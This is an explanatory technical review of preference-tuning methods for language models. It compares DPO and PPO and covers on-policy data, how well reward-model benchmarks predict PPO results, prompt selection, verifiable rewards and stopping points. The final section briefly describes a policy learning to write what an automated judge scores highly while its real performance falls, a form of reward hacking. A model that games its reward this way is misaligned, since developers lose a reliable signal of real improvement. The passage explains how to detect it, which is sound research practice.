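The survey also compares an 8% improvement from better data with a 2.5% improvement from PPO. Both numbers appear in the study's abstract, but they measure different things. The 8% is the best DPO models' gain over the SFT model in truthfulness and instruction following, and the 2.5% is PPO's largest lead over DPO in mathematics. On the overall average, better data added 2.9 points and PPO added 1.2, so better data still helped more, but by a smaller margin than the survey implies.

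### Other comparisons

*Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, which Shusheng Xu and colleagues posted two months before the Ai2 study, found larger advantages for PPO. On HH-RLHF, GPT-4 preferred the PPO model's answer in 42% of comparisons and the DPO model's in 30%. On CodeContest, a set of competitive programming problems, a 34B model solved 15.2% after supervised fine-tuning, 22.4% after PPO and none after DPO, which left it producing meaningless snippets. However, PPO's reward on CodeContest came from running the programs against test cases, which is far more reliable than a learned reward model.

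Xu and colleagues also found that PPO needs large batches. When each update used 64 responses and advantages weren't normalized, PPO cut a 34B model's score on introductory programming problems from 38.6% to 18.0%. Normalizing the advantages brought the score back to 38.1%, and larger batches raised it to 42.3%. Ai2 normalized advantages but used 64 responses per update, so larger batches might have improved its PPO results somewhat.

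Lambert, Morrison and colleagues later trained an early version of the Tülu 3 8B model on UltraFeedback with several algorithms, reusing the 2024 study's settings for PPO.

| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| SFT only | 55.7 |
| DPO | 55.2 |
| PPO, β = 0.0325 | 54.5 |
| PPO, β = 0.05 | 55.5 |
| Length-normalized DPO, best of six settings | 57.3 |
| Length-normalized DPO, worst of six settings | 46.8 |

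Neither standard method improved on the SFT model. Length-normalized DPO, which divides each log-ratio by the number of tokens in the response, did so with two of its six settings. Scores across those six settings ranged over 10.5 points, much more than any difference between algorithms in either study. Reducing training from three passes through the data to one, with everything else the same, raised the score from 53.4 to 57.3. The comparison is uneven, since standard DPO had one try and PPO two, but it shows how easily a difference in tuning can be mistaken for a difference in method.

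Lambert and colleagues tested PPO again later in development, with a newer data mix. It scored slightly below DPO, using a reward model that they had trained once and not tuned. PPO ran for 28 hours on two machines and DPO for 4 hours on one, so PPO used 14 times as much machine time. They thought more tuning might well improve PPO, but chose DPO for learning from preferences. They kept PPO for training on mathematics problems and precise instructions, where a program can check the answer and no reward model is necessary.

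### Fresh responses

In theory both methods have the same optimum, so any real gap between them needs an explanation. One possible explanation is that DPO's loss doesn't depend on the probability of responses outside the data. In a small example from Xu and colleagues, the reference model produces responses A and B half the time each and never produces C, and the data consists of one pair in which A beats B. The DPO loss depends only on the ratio of B's probability to A's, so it reaches its minimum as soon as B's probability is zero. A policy that answers A 10% of the time and C 90% of the time therefore has the same loss as one that always answers A. PPO's objective rules that policy out, because the KL penalty for producing C is infinite.

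No language model gives any text a probability of exactly zero, so the example shows what the loss permits but doesn't predict what training will do. Xu and colleagues' experiments on real models are more persuasive. They trained a 7B model to give safe answers, using a dataset whose responses differed from the model's own. DPO reached a safety rate of 55.4%. Fine-tuning the model on the dataset's safe responses first raised that to 71.8%. When they instead had the fine-tuned model write new responses, labelled those with a reward model and ran DPO on them, the rate was 86.7% after one round and 99.7% after two, about the same as PPO's 99.5%. However, the DPO model was still much less helpful than the PPO model.

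Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, identify a problem that would remain even with unlimited, noiseless data. DPO's derivation assumes that the policy can represent any set of probabilities. A real model has a limited number of parameters, so raising one response's probability changes others too, and DPO produces the compromise that best fits the most common comparisons in the data.

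In their example, three responses have true rewards of 2, 3 and 1, and the policy has a single parameter θ, with probabilities proportional to e^θ, e^−θ and 1. It starts at θ = 0, where all three responses are equally likely and the average reward is 2. Nearly all the data compares the first response with the third, and the first usually wins, so DPO raises θ. This also lowers the probability of the second response, which has the highest reward. With β = 2, DPO ends up near θ = 0.5, and the average reward drops to about 1.88. A reward model fitted to the same comparisons would rank the second response highest, so training against it would lower θ. The example is contrived, and nobody has shown that this mechanism produced the gap in Ai2's results.

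Lanchantin and colleagues at Meta come closest to separating the effect of the algorithm from that of fresher data. They trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with DPO on its own responses, varying how often they updated the copy of the model that generated those responses. They never updated it in offline DPO, updated it at every step in online DPO, and updated it every few steps in semi-online DPO. They compared these with GRPO, a relative of PPO that has no value model. GRPO samples a group of responses to each prompt and calculates each response's advantage by subtracting the group's average reward from that response's reward.

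| Training | Math500 | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 47.4 | 27.3 |
| Offline DPO | 53.7 | 53.2 |
| Semi-online DPO, updated every 10 steps | 57.2 | 81.6 |
| Online DPO | 58.7 | 83.1 |
| GRPO | 58.1 | 75.2 |

The two columns come from separate training runs, one on mathematics, where a program checked the answers, and one on user requests, where a reward model scored the responses. Fresh responses added 5 points in mathematics and 30 on AlpacaEval 2. With fresh responses, DPO did at least as well as GRPO. In mathematics, updating the model that writes the responses only once every 100 steps worked just as well.

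Ai2's 2024 study compared offline DPO with online PPO, so the algorithm and the source of the responses changed together, and either could explain the 0.7-point gain. The Meta results suggest that the source of the responses explains it, though they cover only one starting model. Online DPO also needs something to label the new pairs and has to generate text throughout training, both of which offline DPO avoids.

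Work from 2026 is consistent with this. In *Towards General Preference Alignment* (2026), which trains an image generator, online DPO beat offline DPO on all five measures, by 3 to 19 points. Developers still use offline DPO because it costs less. *OffSeeker* (2026), for example, uses it to train research agents, for which online reinforcement learning is expensive. *OffSeeker* generates the candidate responses with the fine-tuned model itself, so the data at least starts out on-policy.

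Ai2 now uses DPO followed by reinforcement learning. *Olmo 3* applies DPO after supervised fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning that builds on GRPO instead of PPO. *WildTrace* (2026), a study of how to detect training data, repeated these stages for the 7B Instruct model with one pass of DPO and 450 steps of GRPO.

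## Choosing the reward model, the prompts and the stopping point

A developer who picks PPO also has to choose a reward model, a set of prompts and a point at which to stop training. In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, the best reward model raised the overall average by 0.6 points, while mixing in mathematics and code prompts lowered the average. Tests of the reward models themselves predicted PPO's results poorly, and later studies have found the same.

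### Four reward models, three tests

The researchers trained reward models at 13B and 70B parameters, starting from the Tülu 2 models of those sizes. At each size, one reward model learned from UltraFeedback alone and one from a mix of 259,851 pairs, which combined UltraFeedback with five other datasets. They tested all four in three ways:

- RewardBench measures how often a reward model gives the better of two responses the higher score. Guessing would score about 50.
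- In best-of-16, the SFT model writes 16 responses to each test question, and the one the reward model scores highest counts as the answer. The policy is not trained at all.
- In the PPO test, each reward model trains a 13B policy on UltraFeedback's prompts.

| Reward model | RewardBench | Best-of-16 average | PPO overall average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13B, UltraFeedback | 61.0 | 56.9 | 62.2 |
| 13B, mix | 79.8 | 58.3 | 61.6 |
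| 70B, UltraFeedback | 73.6 | 61.1 | 62.8 |
| 70B, mix | 73.9 | 60.6 | 61.8 |

The best-of-16 average covers only the eight benchmarks that require longer written answers, so it isn't comparable with the PPO column. The SFT model scores about 51 on it. (Averaging the paper's own benchmark scores for the 70B mix model gives 59.6 instead of 60.6, but the ranking stays the same.)

Each test ranks the reward models differently. The 13B mix model led RewardBench by a wide margin, but the policy trained with it scored lower than the policy trained with the 13B UltraFeedback model, which came last on RewardBench. The UltraFeedback model did little better than chance on RewardBench's safety pairs, at 52.2%, yet its policy kept the SFT model's safety score of 91.8.

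Only the 70B UltraFeedback reward model led to a higher average after PPO than the 13B UltraFeedback reward model. Most of the gain came from GSM8K, which rose from 53 to 58. GSM8K is one of two benchmarks in one of six categories, so those five points add 0.4 to the overall average. The other three PPO averages are within 0.6 points of each other. The order of those three means little, because the study's two PPO scores on UltraFeedback already differ by half a point.

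More data helped the 13B reward model on both direct tests but did little for the 70B one. On RewardBench's reasoning pairs, which are mostly code, the 70B mix model scored 65.9, below the 13B mix model's 78.1. The researchers suspect that noisy StackExchange data is the cause, because a larger model has more capacity to fit the noise.

### Where the signal goes missing

The GSM8K scores show how much of a reward model's apparent ability reaches the policy. The SFT model starts at 46.0.

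| Reward model | Best-of-16 | PPO | Share of the best-of-16 gain achieved by PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13B, UltraFeedback | 60.5 | 53.0 | 48% |
| 13B, mix | 60.5 | 51.0 | 34% |
| 70B, UltraFeedback | 67.0 | 58.0 | 57% |
| 70B, mix | 67.5 | 51.5 | 26% |

With the 70B mix model, choosing among 16 responses raised the score by 21.5 points, and PPO raised it by 5.5.

PPO can be expected to fall somewhat short of best-of-16. In best-of-16, the reward model chooses among the policy's 16 answers to each test question. After PPO, the policy answers each question once, without the reward model, and what it learned from UltraFeedback's general prompts has to carry over to grade-school mathematics. The policy also changes during PPO, so the reward model has to score responses that the SFT model would rarely write.

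But the 70B UltraFeedback model had the same disadvantages and almost the same best-of-16 score, and the policy trained with it reached 58.0. The mix model could evidently pick out correct solutions, but something about its scores that best-of-16 didn't detect made them less useful for training.

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) offers one possible reason. Suppose a policy gives response A half the time and response B half the time, and B is better. One reward model scores them 0.50 and 0.51, and another scores them 0 and 1. Both rank B first, so they are equally accurate, and best-of-N picks B with either. Reinforcement learning, however, pushes the policy towards B in proportion to how far B's score exceeds the average. That margin is 0.005 with the first reward model and 0.5 with the second, so the first pushes the policy a hundred times less.

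Razin and colleagues capture this with reward variance, the variance of the scores that a reward model gives to the policy's own responses. They put all reward models on a common scale first, since multiplying every score by ten would raise the variance without improving anything. They then prove that the training time needed for a given improvement has a lower bound that grows as

variance^(−1/3)

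so a thousandfold drop in variance raises the bound tenfold. For best-of-N, by contrast, a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal.

To test the theory, they trained a 2.8B model, using a strong reward model as a stand-in for true preferences. They also made a version of that reward model with the same rankings but scores closer together. This version was 100% accurate, yet it improved the policy more slowly than less accurate reward models with roughly three to six times its variance. Accuracy mattered more in longer runs, where the true reward levelled off sooner under inaccurate reward models and sometimes fell.

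*Unpacking DPO and PPO* doesn't report reward variance, so we can't tell whether low variance held back the 70B mix model. Ai2's PPO also normalizes advantages across each batch, which helps when a reward model's scores are too close together on all prompts, but not when the model separates responses well on some prompts and badly on others.

### What a benchmark can predict

Ai2 returned to the question a year later with a harder benchmark and many more reward models. In most of *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), a reward model has to pick the one correct response out of four, mainly on previously unpublished prompts. The paper compares 113 reward models on this benchmark and on best-of-16 with responses from Tülu 3's 8B SFT model. The two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.87.

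They then ran PPO on the same SFT model with 17 of the reward models:

| Reward models | Number | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Built on Tülu 3, with matching prompts | 9 | 49.8–68.7 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| The same, but deliberately poor | 3 | 6.1–42.0 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
| Built on Tülu 3, trained only on other prompts | 2 | 65.6–66.7 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
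| Built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 3 | 69.4–72.9 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |

The SFT model scored 54.1 on the PPO test suite. A very low benchmark score predicted a bad policy, but above about 50, a higher score made no visible difference. The best policy came from a reward model that scored only 55.6 on the benchmark. The nine PPO results in the top row span 1.2 points, the same spread as the four in the 2024 study.

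The best PPO run scored 60.7, against 60.3 for a DPO model trained on the same preference data. That's a thin margin, especially because Malik and colleagues report the best checkpoint from several PPO settings.

The bottom row is the most surprising. The reward models built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct scored highest on the benchmark and in best-of-16, but PPO with them produced some of the worst policies, even though Tülu 3 and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct share a base model and differ only in their later training. These reward models were very good at choosing among the SFT model's responses, so the problem must arise as PPO changes the policy. Lowering β didn't fix it.

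Malik and colleagues advise developers to copy the recipe behind a high-scoring reward model and train their own from the model they are using, instead of downloading the high-scoring one. This is good advice, but the problem it addresses doesn't explain the 2024 result, because both 70B reward models came from the Tülu 2 family, like the policy, and both had trained on UltraFeedback's prompts.

Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) had already cast doubt on leaderboard scores in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*. They had nine reward models label responses from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, trained a copy of the model on each set of labels, and collected 12,190 votes from Chatbot Arena users on the resulting models. Among these top reward models, those with higher RewardBench scores tended to produce worse policies. The largest, with 340B parameters, produced a policy that ranked slightly below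 the original Llama model, though the error bars overlap.

Frick and colleagues' own benchmark had a 77% correlation with the votes. A reward model's scores in its weakest categories predicted the outcome better than its average did, perhaps because a policy can exploit any weak spot during training. But they trained with DPO, so their result may not carry over to PPO.

Researchers are still looking for a better predictor. For reward models meant to reflect individual users' preferences, *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) reports that its scores correlate better with both best-of-N and PPO results than other benchmarks' scores do. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026), Shang, Strauss and colleagues weight each ranking mistake by how much it would harm training. This usually predicts the trained policy's performance better than plain accuracy does, but the correlation can still be weak.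 For now, the only dependable way to find out how well a reward model will work in PPO is to run PPO with it.

### Choosing the prompts

PPO prompts need no labels, so developers can take them from almost anywhere. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open training recipe, uses 75,815 prompts from HH-RLHF and ignores that dataset's responses and preference labels during training. An open reward model scores the policy's new responses instead.

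*Unpacking DPO and PPO* first tested whether training on prompts from one domain improves performance in that domain. The researchers trained policies on three sets of prompts: questions from GSM8K's training set, mathematics prompts from other sources, and 20,000 random UltraFeedback prompts. For the second set, they had Tülu 2 70B tag prompts from UltraFeedback and two collections of real chatbot conversations, then kept the mathematics prompts with the fewest other tags.

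PPO with GSM8K's training questions and a 70B reward model raised the GSM8K score from the SFT model's 46 to 62, the study's best PPO result on that benchmark. The 70B reward models reached about 67 with best-of-16, so PPO achieves much of that gain when it trains on questions like those in the test.

Prompts that suit the task are only useful if the reward model can judge the answers, and weaker reward models couldn't make use of the new prompts. The 13B UltraFeedback reward model gave worse results with either mathematics set than with UltraFeedback's own prompts, probably because it scored unfamiliar questions badly. Even the 70B UltraFeedback reward model did poorly with the mathematics prompts from other sources.

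The second test was whether mixing in mathematics and code prompts would make a better general model. The researchers pooled 20,000 of each with all of UltraFeedback's prompts, then drew 60,908 at random to match UltraFeedback's size. The table shows how scores changed compared with using UltraFeedback's prompts alone.

| Reward model | GSM8K | Coding | Overall average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13B, UltraFeedback | +1.5 | +0.1 | −0.3 |
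| 13B, mix | −0.5 | −3.0 | −0.7 |
| 70B, UltraFeedback | −1.5 | +1.1 | −0.4 |
| 70B, mix | +0.5 | −1.2 | −0.7 |

The overall average fell with all four reward models, and neither mathematics nor coding improved consistently. Using the whole pool didn't help either. The researchers think that because UltraFeedback is already varied enough, shifting the balance towards mathematics and code slightly reduces performance on other tasks.

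The same change hurt Llama 3 8B much more. With the 70B UltraFeedback reward model, the mixed prompts lowered the overall average from 65.8 to 58.9, below the SFT model's 61.3. Reasoning fell from 60.8 to 40.6, truthfulness from 72.8 to 62.4 and coding from 55.0 to 48.2. In its text, "Unpacking DPO and PPO" says only that mixed prompts did not improve performance, and describes this as similar to the trend in the other experiments, although the average fell by 6.9 points here, compared with 0.4 in the earlier experiment.

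The paper doesn't explain this result. The run may have been unstable, or the reward model, which came from the Llama 2 family, may have been a poor match for a Llama 3 policy. The reward model worked well with UltraFeedback's prompts, so a mismatch alone can't be the cause, but a mismatch combined with unfamiliar prompts might be. One run isn't enough to tell which explanation is right. Developers who follow the study's advice to add prompts from their own domain should also check performance in other domains.

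### Checking answers instead of scoring them

If the reward model is the weak link on mathematics prompts, one solution is to do without it, as Ai2 did when it kept PPO for Tülu 3's checkable tasks. It called the method reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The program that checks the answer supplies the reward:

reward = 10 if the answer is correct, 0 if not

The KL penalty still applied. The prompts were 7,473 training questions from GSM8K, 7,500 from the harder mathematics benchmark MATH, and 14,973 instructions with constraints that a program can check, such as a minimum length. GSM8K's training questions had worked best in the earlier prompt experiment, but this time each one needed a known answer.

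This training, which Ai2 applied after DPO, improved scores on the targeted skills but raised the overall average only from 64.4 to 64.8 for the 8B model and from 75.9 to 76.0 for the 70B model. Adding a reward model's score to the answer check made the results worse on GSM8K and noisier overall.

An answer check can be wrong too. Shang and colleagues point out that such checks usually ignore the intermediate steps and sometimes misread the final answer, and that a program can pass its tests and still have bugs. They also show that a more generous check can slow learning. In their simplified model, if responses have nothing in common with each other, training favours each one at a rate of

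probability of the response × (its reward − the average reward)

Suppose a policy gives a correct answer 1% of the time, a partly correct one 30% of the time and a wrong one otherwise. If the rewards are 1, 0.5 and 0, the average reward is 0.16. Multiplying each answer's probability by the amount its reward exceeds the average gives a rate of about 0.008 for the correct answer and 0.102 for the partly correct one, so the policy first moves towards the partly correct answer. Without partial credit, training favours only the correct answer. Partial credit is most harmful when partly correct answers are much more common than correct ones at the start.

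### When to stop

PPO can raise the reward long after the policy has stopped getting better. The KL penalty's β and the number of passes through the prompts control how far PPO optimizes the reward. For a response with a log-ratio of 20, the penalty subtracts 1.0 from the score when β is 0.05, 0.65 when β is 0.0325 and 0.2 when β is 0.01.

The researchers tried values of β from 0.01 to 0.05. With the 13B UltraFeedback reward model, overall performance dropped sharply as β shrank. With the 70B model, performance held up better at lower values and peaked at one of them, so the researchers used 0.0325 for larger reward models and 0.05 otherwise. The 0.6-point gain from the larger reward model therefore includes the benefit of a weaker penalty. A large reward model may also be easier to tune, since a poor choice of β does less harm.

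To see the effect of longer training, they ran their best setup for three passes instead of one. The benchmarks peaked at different times:

- AlpacaEval 2, on which GPT-4 judges the responses, kept improving.
- GSM8K peaked after one pass and then fell.
- IFEval peaked after about 500 steps, or half a pass, and then fell.
- MMLU hardly changed.

Lowering β also made AlpacaEval 2 and GSM8K scores diverge. A developer who watched only AlpacaEval 2 would conclude that more training and a lower β were always better. The main runs lasted one pass over the data, which is already past the point where IFEval peaked in this experiment. This may partly explain why PPO did worse than DPO on IFEval.

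A rising reward during training doesn't guarantee that the policy is improving. *R-Align* (2026) compares two reward models, both of them language models, that had similar benchmark scores. Each was used to train an 8B policy, and the reward rose steadily in both runs. One policy kept improving, but the other's average score across general, science, code and instruction-following tests collapsed.

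*Unpacking DPO and PPO* recommends testing on a wide range of benchmarks and warns against relying only on those that use a language model as judge. A developer can do this by saving checkpoints throughout the run and testing each one on both judged tasks and tasks with checkable answers. If the judged scores rise while the others fall, the policy is probably learning to write what the judge scores highly. No single checkpoint will be best at everything, so the developer has to decide which skills matter most. It's safer to choose the checkpoint using a separate set of development tests, as Ai2 did for Tülu 3, because picking the best of many on the final benchmarks inflates the reported score.
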